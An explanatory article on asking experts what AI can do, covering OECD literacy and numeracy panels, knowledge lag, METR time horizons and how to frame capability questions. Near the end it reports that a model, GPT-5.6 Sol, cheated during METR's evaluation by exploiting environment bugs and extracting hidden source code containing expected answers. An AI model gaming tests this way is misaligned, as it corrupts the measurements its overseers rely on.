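# Asking experts what AI can do when their knowledge may be out of date

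## What it means to ask experts what AI can do

Expert elicitation is a structured way to collect judgements, usually with stated uncertainty, from people with relevant knowledge. Governments and risk analysts use it when measurements are scarce and a decision cannot wait for better ones. Baret, Révai and colleagues describe the practice in a chapter on method for AI and the Future of Skills, a project of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). An organiser words the questions, recruits experts, collects their answers separately or in discussion, and combines them into a single estimate, or into two or three if the experts belong to distinct schools of thought. Averaging over several people reduces random error, and managing the process limits the harm from groupthink.

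Expert judgement can be useful even though anyone with access to an AI system can test it, because the tests leave gaps. Researchers test systems all the time, mostly with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. The best result achieved on a task by a given date is the state of the art. But benchmarks exist mainly where researchers are already working, as the OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* points out, so many tasks that matter in ordinary jobs have none. Nor does anybody combine the scores into measures of broad abilities that a policy maker would recognise. A ministry that wants to know whether AI can do the reading in a clerk's job may find only a score for recognising when two sentences mean the same thing.

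Testing has broadened since then but has not closed the gap. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It includes tasks that call for judgement, one of which asked models to design new AI evaluations, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even this direct test relied on expert judgement, because METR's own researchers scored the designs. They considered none of them useful.

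AI evaluators also use the word "elicitation" for choosing the tools, prompts and settings that bring out a model's best performance. METR does this on a small set of practice tasks before each measurement, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Below, elicitation refers only to asking experts.

### Judgements about today and forecasts

A present-capability judgement is an expert's assessment of what AI systems can do today. A forecast is a judgement, given as a probability or a range, about a result that nobody knows yet. An OECD pilot in 2016 asked computer scientists to judge whether AI at the time could answer the questions in an adult skills test and to forecast whether AI could do so five years later. Other exercises, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, mainly collect forecasts.

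The difference between rating current AI and forecasting future AI matters most when experts disagree. Baret and colleagues write that rating current AI is "not primarily a forecasting task" and that current capabilities "should be knowable". Two people with the same facts can reasonably differ about 2030. If they differ about whether any system can pass a particular exam this month, one of them is probably missing a result, or they have understood the question differently. Somebody could in principle settle the matter by running the system, although the task may have no test or the company that built the system may not give outsiders access. Even so, disagreement about the present is a good reason to look for more information before averaging the experts' answers.

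Forecasts also contain a judgement, usually unstated, about what AI can do now, because anyone who predicts where AI will be in a year starts from where they think it is today.

### Why experts' knowledge falls behind

Knowledge lag is the time between someone achieving a result and an expert's judgement taking account of it. Specialisation causes some of this lag. Information about current systems is scattered, highly technical and quick to change, and Baret and colleagues concluded that no individual can know all the recent results that bear on a question. Sometimes only one or a few members of a panel have heard of the system that can do the task. Baret and colleagues' panels consisted largely of computer scientists who specialise in AI. A domain expert, who specialises in a field where people apply AI, such as virology or mathematics, may have no professional reason to follow AI research.

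Reading the literature is of limited help, because studies often appear long after the models they cover. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf and colleagues, 2026) measured the time between the release of the newest model family named in a medical study and the study's publication. (Large language models are the systems behind chatbots.) By the second quarter of 2026 the mean lag was 6.08 quarters, about a year and a half, and it had been growing by roughly 0.3 quarters each quarter. Randomised controlled trials, which doctors tend to trust most, had a lag 4.62 quarters longer than the reference group of studies. A physician who waits for trial evidence is forming a view of systems that may be more than two years old.

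In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) looked at how strong the tested models were instead of how old. They found 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, and placed the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Among the 12,668 papers they could score, the median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best one publicly available at the time of testing, and this gap grew by about 4 points a year. For comparison, 7.9 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.5, two models from the AI company Anthropic that are one major version and one price tier apart.

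The exact size of the gap is uncertain. Most papers do not say when the tests were run, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate many of the dates. In the 746 papers that do say, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who report carefully may also test better models, or the estimated dates may inflate the gap. Either way, the typical paper tests a model that is behind the frontier. This is often unclear from the abstract, since about half of the abstracts (52.5%) state a conclusion about AI in general instead of about the model tested. Someone who reads only the abstract could mistake one weak model's failure for a limit of the technology.

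These papers also give indirect evidence of which models specialists have available. In some, researchers tested a cheaper version of a model when a stronger one was available, such as GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o, though Gringras and Salahshoor do not know why they chose as they did. Staff at the AI companies are at the other extreme. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, puts its median researcher's daily use of AI agents in October 2026 at $2,400 at list prices, and the figure at the 90th percentile at $23,000. Neither source surveys what experts use from day to day, but they show how much two AI specialists' experience of AI can differ if one last tried a free chatbot in the winter and the other works at OpenAI.

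In 2026 an outside expert could pay for access to AI systems, know every public result, and still be behind, because some of the strongest systems stayed inside the companies that built them. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic that autumn, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the systems behind the speed-up were unreleased, and Anthropic had finished training three of them between July and October. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community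 is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

### Time horizons and how fast they double

Measuring the size of a lag requires a measure of capability that has no ceiling and changes at a known rate. The best-known candidate is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. Kwa and colleagues at METR proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

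METR hires professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. (For some tasks, including most of the longest, it has to rely on estimates.) It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that gives the chance of success for each length of task. In one simple form the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, since p is one half when t equals h. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the system works unattended for two hours, or that it can do whatever a person can do in two hours. The tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the human yardstick is closer to a new hire than to someone who already knows the project.

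Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR (2026) repeated the calculation with 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time was 196 days for the whole series, 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The result also depends on the choice of tasks, as the old set had given 109 days for the period since 2024. METR corrected a mistake in its calculations that March, and since May it has warned that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The November update adds much longer tasks, and Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. It gives the doubling time on the earlier plot as four months, which is close to METR's 131 days.

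The pace of METR's time horizon trend seems better known than its level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

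A more serious objection comes from Naam, who argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons are far shorter on the messy tasks people do inside OpenAI and Google than on benchmarks. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the METR trend would predict. METR grants part of this. It calls its tasks much "cleaner" than real work, and when it extended the method to areas such as self-driving in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), it found similar exponential trends at different absolute levels. Only Naam's claim about growth would change the arithmetic below, because old knowledge goes out of date more slowly if horizons double more slowly. That claim rests on just five months, but the software figure still may not apply to office work.

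### Being wrong about the level and being wrong about the rate

Suppose that time horizons double every four months. One expert knows this rate, but her picture of AI is eight months old. Her answers are too low by a factor of four, whether the question is about today or next year. A second expert knows today's level exactly but believes that doubling takes seven months. He expects growth of 3.3 times over the next year when the true figure is 8, so his forecast is too low by a factor of 2.4. His forecast for two years ahead is too low by a factor of 6. Showing the first expert the latest results would correct her answers, but it wouldn't help the second, who has already seen them.

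Well-informed people do make the second expert's mistake. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) describes how a researcher who now works at METR made forecasts for the year on 14 January 2026, and about a month later judged those on software engineering "much too conservative". The findings at Anthropic also surprised specialists. METR estimated that benchmark scores for the company's models had been growing since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The blogger Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Zvi also notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a single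 jump. Experts who cannot see restricted models can therefore misjudge how fast AI is improving as well as what it can already do.

### What a lag costs

If a capability doubles every D months, an estimate based on information L months old is too low by a factor of 2^(L/D). With a doubling time of four months and a lag of eight, that factor is 2², or 4, so an expert who has in mind a system with a one-hour horizon is judging one whose horizon is now four hours. If the organiser then takes six months to run the survey and publish it, the answers describe AI as it was 14 months earlier, and the factor rises to 2^3.5, or about 11, only part of which is due to the experts.

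The answer depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Picture 8 months old | Picture 14 months old |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (METR, whole series) | too low by 2.4 times | too low by 4.5 times |
| 131 days (METR, since 2023) | 3.6 times | 9.6 times |
| 4 months (the example) | 4 times | 11 times |
| 89 days (METR, since 2024) | 6.7 times | 28 times |

A factor of four also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

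The arithmetic fails altogether for scores that cannot exceed 100%. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. Two more doublings would bring it to 184%, which is meaningless. METR's curve levels off instead. With b set to 1 for simplicity, a system with a one-hour horizon succeeds at 11% of eight-hour tasks. Eight months later, at the four-month pace, the horizon is four hours and the score is 33%. Further steps of eight months bring it to 67%, 89% and 97%. The horizon quadruples at every step, but an estimate that is eight months out of date is too low by 22 points at the first step, then 33, 22 and 8.

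The odds of success, the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, do keep multiplying under this curve. OpenAI's rise from 23% to 46% takes the odds from 0.30 to 0.85, a factor of about 2.9. So an organiser needs to know where on the curve an old percentage lay to correct it for its age. Near the top, almost no correction is needed, because an expert who last looked when the score was 97% can be at most three points out on that benchmark, however much the systems have improved since.

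## Why experts disagree about the same system

Correcting an expert's answer for out-of-date knowledge only makes sense if the expert answered the question the organiser meant to ask. Between 2016 and 2022, the OECD repeatedly asked computer scientists whether AI could answer the questions in its Survey of Adult Skills, which tests reading (literacy) and everyday mathematics (numeracy). They mostly agreed about reading. On mathematics, some thought AI could answer nearly all the questions, while others thought it could answer almost none. Much of this disagreement arose because they interpreted the OECD's question differently.

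### What the OECD asked

In the 2016 pilot, 11 computer scientists spent two days together and answered Yes, Maybe or No for each test question. Some used "Maybe" to mean that they were uncertain and others to mean a hesitant yes, according to the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023). For the follow-up in December 2021, the OECD therefore asked how confident the experts were that AI technology could carry out the task. They chose either "Don't know" or a rating from 0% (a firm no) to 100% (a firm yes) in steps of 25 points, with 50% meaning "maybe". A weakness of the new scale is that it combines what AI can do and how sure the expert is into a single number.

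Six of the 11 experts in 2021 had also taken part in the pilot. All 11 had two weeks to rate 57 literacy and 56 numeracy questions online (OECD, 2023). Ten days later they met online for four hours, each with a handout that showed their own ratings beside the group average. The process loosely followed the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously in rounds and see the group's answers between rounds, but these experts could also email each other throughout.

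Nobody had built an AI system for this test, so the experts rated an imaginary one. It had to use current techniques, meaning ones the research literature already covered well enough. A research team would have one year and USD 1 million to adapt those techniques to the test. The team would build two systems, one for all the literacy questions and one for all the numeracy questions.

The first group of experts disagreed strongly about how well AI could do on the numeracy test. In September 2022 the OECD asked four more experts, all specialists in mathematical reasoning by AI, to rate numeracy again under revised instructions. They received a summary of the skills the test measures, with nine sample questions, and had to describe a system for the whole test before rating how it would do on each question. The OECD also replaced the million-dollar budget, which the first group had found unrealistic,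 with that of a major commercial AI project, and let the specialists ignore trivial obstacles such as having to click on an answer.

### How far apart the answers were

The OECD counted ratings of 75% and 100% as yes and ratings of 0% and 25% as no, and left out "Maybe" and "Don't know". The table combines figures from the OECD's *Experts’ assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy* and *Changes in AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy between 2016 and 2021*.

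| | Literacy | Numeracy |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 11 | 15 |
| Questions | 57 | 56 |
| Questions with a simple majority | 54 | 53 |
| Questions with a two-thirds majority | 48 | 18 |
| The same, if 25% and 75% count for less | 30 | 3 |
| Average size of the majority | 78% | 62% |
| Answers of "Maybe" or "Don't know" | 20% | 12% |

Five of the 15 experts who rated numeracy gave average ratings between 0 and 20%, and four gave averages between 80 and 100%. Average ratings for literacy also varied widely, but only from 46% to 100%.

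The experts' ratings also changed oddly between 2016 and 2021. By majority vote, the share of literacy questions AI could answer rose from 55% to 80%, which fits the arrival of large language models in that period. The share of numeracy questions fell by 14 percentage points. It fell by 19 points at difficulty Level 3 (16 in the OECD's later volume) and by 35 points among the hardest questions. AI had not become worse at arithmetic, and the OECD calls the decline implausible.

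The decline reverses among the six experts who took part twice. By their majority vote, the share of numeracy questions AI could answer rose from 54% to 93% at Level 3 and from 20% to 60% for the hardest questions. The fall in the full group must therefore come from the people who joined or left. The three most sceptical raters of 2016 all came back, so the five who left had been more optimistic than those three.

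Even among the six, one person's ratings greatly affected the average. Kenneth Forbus's average rating for numeracy rose from 51% to 98%, Arthur Graesser's from 21% to 59%, Ernest Davis's from 19% to 48% and Jim Spohrer's from 91% to 98%. Jerry Hobbs's went from 98% to 95%. Vasile Rus, a computer scientist at the University of Memphis, went from 70% to 2%. The average rise is about 24 points without him and about 8 with him. Rus explained that in 2021 he had imagined a more general system, one that would handle such tasks as flexibly as a person does, and that he had not become more pessimistic about AI. His literacy rating, the only one of the six to fall, did so for the same reason.

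### Measuring agreement

Majority size is the share of the yes and no votes that falls on the larger side. If one question gets six yes and four no, and another gets two yes and eight no, the majorities are 60% and 80%, and the average is 70%. Majority size can't be below 50%, so the 62% in numeracy is only 12 points above the minimum.

If every expert who voted yes or no had tossed a coin instead, about 15 of the 56 numeracy questions would have had a two-thirds majority, and the average majority would have been about 61%. The experts' actual figures were 18 questions and 62%. For literacy, chance would have produced about 21 two-thirds majorities on the 57 questions, but the experts produced 48.

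Some of the numeracy experts almost always answered yes and others almost always answered no, so they weren't guessing. The size of the majority can't reveal this because it is calculated separately for each question, and two fixed camps of similar size would produce majorities about as narrow as random answers would. An organiser should also calculate each expert's average across all the questions. If the averages cluster at both ends, the experts probably disagree about something that affects the whole exercise. If the averages cluster in the middle while the votes on single questions are split, the disagreement is more likely to be about particular tasks.

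The interquartile range is the width of the band that holds the middle half of the answers, and it can show disagreement that an average hides. A panel that splits evenly between 0% and 100% averages about 50%, as does a panel in which everyone answers "Maybe", but the interquartile range is 100 points for the split panel and zero for the other. The pilot's original report averaged the ratings, and the OECD later warned that averages near 50% on the harder numeracy questions reflect disagreement rather than middling AI performance.

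Kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much experts agree beyond what chance would produce, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. If two experts agree on 60% of the questions and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is 0.2. Baret and colleagues report that kappa in the OECD's studies was generally low. But kappa can be low even when experts agree on most questions. If two experts each say yes to 90% of the questions and agree on 85% of them, kappa is only 0.17, because chance alone would give 82% agreement. On easy questions, where nearly everyone says yes, the size of the majority is a better guide to agreement.

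### Different readings of the task

Experts who know the same facts can give opposite ratings, as their discussion of one numeracy question shows. The question presents a salesperson's travel log and asks how much she can claim for her last trip, which is the number of miles times a rate per mile, plus a fixed daily amount. According to the OECD, one group argued that developers could train a question-answering system on enough similar tables, and rated the question high. Another group conceded that this might work for a single question, but rated the question low because they doubted that anyone could build one system for this question and all the others.

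The experts also disagreed about a literacy question that shows two bar charts and asks for two countries whose values fall in a certain range. They split evenly on several questions with graphs, although they generally agreed that reading charts was still hard for AI. The optimists thought a team could train a system on similar charts within a year for a million dollars. The pessimists replied that no general system existed for arithmetic problems in text, graphs and images, and that building one would take breakthroughs that the budget could not buy.

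The instructions said that one system should answer all the questions. Some experts instead treated each type of question as its own problem, as AI researchers normally do. Others went further than the instructions and imagined a system that could also answer similar questions not on the test. These interpretations could differ more for numeracy than for literacy, because the numeracy questions mix tables, maps, photographs and graphs.

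The experts' ratings tended to match their descriptions of how they would build the system, and each rating is reasonable for the system that the expert imagined. One of the optimists proposed a collection of specialised systems, with a program that sends each question to the right one. The experts granted that this was possible with enough training data, but such a collection would be useless outside the test and would break if the questions changed slightly. An expert who gave a mid-range rating wanted to engineer separate components for language, analogy, images and problem solving. Some who gave low ratings imagined a single model trained on many kinds of tasks and data at once, which was still under development in 2021.

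The four specialists' ratings show that fixing one ambiguity can expose another. The specialists found the instructions clear and had no trouble with the range of questions. They also had much the same view of current AI and the same forecast, but their ratings ran from very low to mostly positive because they interpreted the year of preparation differently. Three reasoned that AI was improving so fast at mathematics that a project started that day would succeed in less than a year. The fourth rated the techniques of September 2022, which could not yet solve the test, though he agreed that AI would probably solve it within a year.

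### Different fields and unequal knowledge

Baret and colleagues suggest that differences between the experts' fields could explain part of the spread. Someone who works on language may not know how far image recognition has come, and so may underrate AI on questions with pictures. This is plausible, especially for numeracy, but the evidence is thin. In the OECD's main comparison by field, the original 11 experts and the four specialists reached similar results. The specialists also disagreed with each other although they all worked on the same subject, so a wide spread can occur without a difference of field.

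Unequal knowledge of the latest results is harder to rule out. Baret and colleagues say that this and the framing of the task largely explain why experts who agreed in discussion gave such different ratings. Experts tended to rely on the test results they happened to know. AI researchers had paid little attention to numeracy until 2021, so there were fewer results to know, and then the area changed quickly. Between the two rounds of ratings, Google developed Minerva, a language model further trained on quantitative problems. An expert who hadn't heard of it by September 2022 would have had a poor idea of the state of the art.

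Some evidence suggests that missing knowledge was not the main cause of disagreement. Experts who know their knowledge is out of date should answer "Don't know" or "Maybe", and the numeracy raters chose these less often than the literacy raters (12% against 20%). However, this only counts against ignorance the experts were aware of, since someone who has never heard of a result can be confidently wrong. The discussions of the travel log and the bar charts are better evidence, because the two sides largely agreed on what AI could do and argued over what should count.

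The OECD has one direct check on what experts knew, from a different test. In 2022 it asked experts to rate AI on science questions from PISA, its test for 15-year-olds, and it later had researchers run GPT-3.5, a language model from that year, on 16 of them. GPT-3.5 answered 12 correctly. The OECD concludes that experts can correctly assess current AI, although they are often uncertain. But if an average rating above 50% counts as a yes, the experts were right about 13 questions, only one more than if they had said yes to all 16. Their three mistakes were close calls, with ratings of 47%, 55% and 62%. The experts were also rating what a team could build with current techniques, so one model's failure does not prove them wrong. The average ratings also don't show how unequally knowledge was spread among the experts.

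The meeting in 2021 changed some experts' minds, although none of the 11 changed their ratings afterwards. Baret and colleagues report that experts in their studies often said aloud how they would now rate a question but didn't return to the 113-question survey to enter the new number. So we can't conclude from the unchanged ratings that hearing about missing results from colleagues made no difference, or that missing results didn't cause the split.

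### How far the causes can be told apart

The specialists' round cannot separate the causes, because the OECD replaced the experts and rewrote the instructions at the same time, after nine months of fast progress in AI. The specialists' result was 12 points lower than the original group's on Level 2 questions and somewhat higher at the other levels. The OECD infers from this that neither the new instructions nor the new expertise had much effect on the group's ratings.

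That conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows. Effects in opposite directions could have cancelled out, for example if asking for a single system pushed the ratings down while recent progress pushed them up. The comparison also concerns the level of the ratings, and an organiser who wants to understand disagreement should look at their spread. The spread did shrink. The standard deviation of the experts' averages was 35.1 points among the 11 and 24.0 among the four. With only four people in the second group this could easily be luck. The ratio of the variances is about 2, and a standard statistical test would want a ratio of nearly 9 before calling it a real difference. (The test assumes bell-shaped data, which these are not, so this is only a rough guide.)

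Comparing literacy with numeracy does not settle why experts disagree either. The same 11 people rated both tests under the same instructions, so general optimism or pessimism about AI can't be the whole explanation for the split in numeracy. But the split could come from different readings of the questions, since numeracy questions are more varied, or from unequal knowledge, since AI researchers had studied them less. In the PISA study, experts used the revised framing and their averages had a standard deviation below 18 points, but the framing may not be the reason, because the science questions are mostly text and may simply have been easier to rate.

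Of the three explanations for the disagreement, the best supported is that experts interpreted the question differently. Rus shows how large this effect can be, since one person's answer on the same test changed by 68 points with a change of interpretation, nearly the whole distance between the two camps. The item discussions and the specialists' argument about the year also support this explanation. Unequal knowledge probably contributed, but the OECD did not test what each expert knew, so the size of its effect is unknown. Differences of field have the least support. The evidence is too limited to assign a percentage to each cause.

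However, nearly all the evidence for different readings comes from the experts' own explanations, some given after they saw how far they were from the group. A person who doubts AI may choose the strict reading because of those doubts. If so, rewriting the instructions would leave part of the disagreement in place, as it did with the specialists, although in that case the experts could point to a real gap in the wording.

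An experiment could better show how much experts' ratings depend on which kind of system they have in mind and whether they have seen the latest results. The organiser would randomly assign half the experts to rate a system built separately for each question and the other half to rate a single system for all the questions. A random half of each group would also receive a summary of the latest results. Eleven experts are far too few for this, but a small panel can get some of the same information if each expert rates the questions under both assumptions about the system.

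### The projections for 2026

The OECD also asked the experts what AI would be able to do in 2026, so their answers can now be checked. In 2021, the majority expected AI to be able to answer each literacy and numeracy question by then, which gave a projection of 100% on both tests. The four specialists each gave a single rating for the whole numeracy test, and these ratings also came out at 100%. A projection of 100% means only that most of the experts leaned towards yes on each question. It would have been the same if everyone had answered 75% throughout.

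In the pilot, three experts had already made more cautious projections for 2026. They expected AI to answer 80% of the hardest literacy questions and 40% of the hardest numeracy questions. Their numeracy projection was lower than the full panel's estimate of what AI could do in 2016, about 75%. These three had given current AI the lowest numeracy ratings on the panel, which seems to have lowered their forecast.

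In 2021 the experts who gave low ratings were waiting for a single model that could handle many kinds of tasks in text and images. The leading chatbots of 2026 are models of that kind. A user can give one a photograph of a travel log and ask it to work out the claim, without a year of preparation or a million dollars. OpenAI also estimates that its agents succeed at 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, far longer than a question about a bar chart takes. On this evidence, the forecast of 40% for the hardest numeracy questions was much too low.

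The projection of 100% looks roughly right, but none of this evidence is a score on the Survey of Adult Skills. Success at long research tasks does not guarantee that a model can count bottles in a photograph. In the 2016 pilot, the experts gave AI their lowest rating on a question of this kind because packaging hid many of the bottles. A few mistakes on such questions would make the 100% projection wrong. Running a current model on all 113 questions, without special preparation, and reporting each result would show whether the projection is correct.

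The old disagreement about scope should also matter less for a test like this one. When the same model answers a single question and the whole test, the narrow and general readings lead to nearly the same rating. The two readings still lead to different ratings when developers have to build something specifically for the task.

### Diagnosing a disagreement

An organiser who finds a split like the one in numeracy can learn a lot from experts' written reasons by asking for the right ones. The OECD asked its experts to explain every rating. It also asked which parts of a task AI could do if it could not do the whole, but so few experts answered that the OECD dropped the question. Three short answers are probably more useful than a long explanation of each rating: what system the expert has in mind and when it would have to exist, the most recent relevant result they know of and its date, and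 which part of the task they expect the system to fail at. Experts need to describe the system only once for each group of similar questions.

Before the meeting, someone who hasn't seen the ratings should sort the reasons by likely cause, because knowing the ratings makes it tempting to attribute every low one to ignorance. The examples in the table follow arguments the OECD's experts made, except in the row on old results and the last row.

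| What the expert writes or says | Likely cause | What to ask next |
|---|---|---|
| AI could do this question, but not the whole test | Reading of the scope | How would you rate a system built for this question alone? |
| It will work before the year of preparation is over | Reading of the time frame | How would you rate a system that exists today? |
| The newest result mentioned is a year old | Knowledge | Does this newer result change your rating? |
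| The language part is easy, but the images may be a problem | Field, or a real weakness of AI | What do the panel's image specialists say? |
| Same system, same results, different rating | A real difference of opinion | Which test would settle it? |

The meeting should then go through the most divided questions, starting with the experts who gave the highest and lowest ratings. Suppose one expert gave the travel log question 100% and another gave it 0%. The organiser asks both to rate a system built for that question alone, and the second expert moves to 75%. The organiser then shows them a recent result on reading tables, and the second expert moves to 100%. Here, 75 points of the gap came from interpreting the question differently, and 25 came from the second expert not knowing about the recent result.

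The order in which the organiser clarifies a question and presents a new result can affect the expert's answer. An expert who still thinks the question is about a system for the whole test may dismiss a result about tables, so showing that result first could make knowledge look unimportant to the disagreement. The organiser can guard against this by clarifying the meaning first for half of the questions and presenting the new result first for the other half.

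Experts have to record their new ratings during the meeting, since the OECD's experience suggests that they won't return to the survey afterwards. That limits how many questions the panel can discuss. In literacy, only nine questions lacked a two-thirds majority, and a four-hour meeting could cover them all. In numeracy, 38 questions lacked one, which leaves about six minutes for each. With that many, it makes more sense to choose a few questions of each type, agree on what the panel is rating, and then ask everyone to rate the rest again before they leave.

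## Writing a question that fixes what is being judged

It is easiest to settle what a panel is rating before anyone answers. The OECD gave its experts a budget and a deadline, but they still rated different systems. An organiser therefore has to write down every condition that could change the answer, and a question about what AI can do has at least eight.

| What to state | Why the answer depends on it |
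|---|---|
| Which systems count: on general sale, open to selected customers, or internal to a company | Outsiders may be unable to use the strongest ones |
| The date | The state of the art may change between the survey and the report |
| The tools and software around the model | The same model can fail with one set-up and succeed with another |
| The spending limit | Some results cost more than paying a person to do the work |
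| The number of attempts | Extra attempts raise the score, but they help a user only if someone can tell which attempt worked |
| The success rate | Succeeding half the time is impressive in research and useless in payroll |
| The human comparison | "Human level" can mean a passer-by or a professional |
| The source that will settle it, and its counting rules | Two people can otherwise call the same result a pass and a fail |

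Even "released" needs a definition. When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, a limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT users got it some days later. In between, two experts could have given opposite answers about whether it had been released, and both would have been telling the truth.

A system's score can depend heavily on how many attempts it gets. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, notes that Astra scored 99.2% "within four attempts" on SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering. Its score on a single attempt could be as low as 70%, because a system that fails 30% of the time would fail four independent attempts in a row only 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴).

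The required success rate matters as much. In the simple form of METR's curve, where b is 1, a system with a 50% time horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour and a 99% horizon of under two and a half minutes.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's results in two harnesses, which are the software that connects a model to a test. In the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI-designed features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

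| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Astra did far better in OpenAI's Provider Adapter harness with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Every Standard run cost more than $26,000, and every Provider Adapter run cost less than $24,000. A question with a $25,000 spending limit would therefore have excluded all the Standard results, even if it didn't specify a harness.

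Both scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare different companies' models on equal terms, and the other to measure how well a model does with the features its maker built for it. An organiser needs the Standard score to rank companies and the other score to establish the state of the art.

Mixing the two also distorts the apparent speed of progress. According to *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, by the technology news site TNW, the comparison that spread after the launch was 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra's gain over Sol was 55 points instead of 92. TNW admits that its own launch story made the same mistake. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the effect of retaining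 Sol's reasoning and condensing its history.

The human comparison on this benchmark also needs care because it leaves out people who gave up on a level. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took, for each level, the median number of moves among those who completed it. Astra needed fewer moves on 96% of levels, so it beat the typical successful player, who may be better than the typical person. Costs are even harder to compare. Participants received about $12.78 per game before bonuses, while the energy their brains used would cost 0.067 cents as electricity. If a question lets AI spend "as much as a human", its writer has to specify that this means wages.

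### What counts as a success

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model often cheated. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR's standard rule is to count attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gives a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 because this leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the lowest figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while the highest is nearly seven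 working weeks.

The highest figure is 24 times the lowest, which is a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. An expert whose knowledge of AI is eight months old is off by only a factor of four, so the counting rule matters more here than the knowledge lag.

If an organiser had asked whether Sol's horizon would exceed 16 hours, naming METR as the source would not have settled the question. The answer is no under METR's standard rule and yes under the other two, and METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. The organiser would have needed to specify the standard rule and the point estimate, and to say what happens if the source publishes a number it does not consider robust. One reasonable option is to cancel the question.

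The organiser should also check whether the source is free to publish an unwelcome result. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but it also says OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information.

### Predicting votes instead of events

No test measures AI progress in general, so there is no obvious way to settle a question about it. In the first survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute dealt with this by making the panel itself the judge. It described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and asked respondents to predict what percentage of panelists would, at that time, choose each one as the best match for the state of AI. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute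 reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

Bouchard (2025) pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may think the candidate is 90% likely to win.

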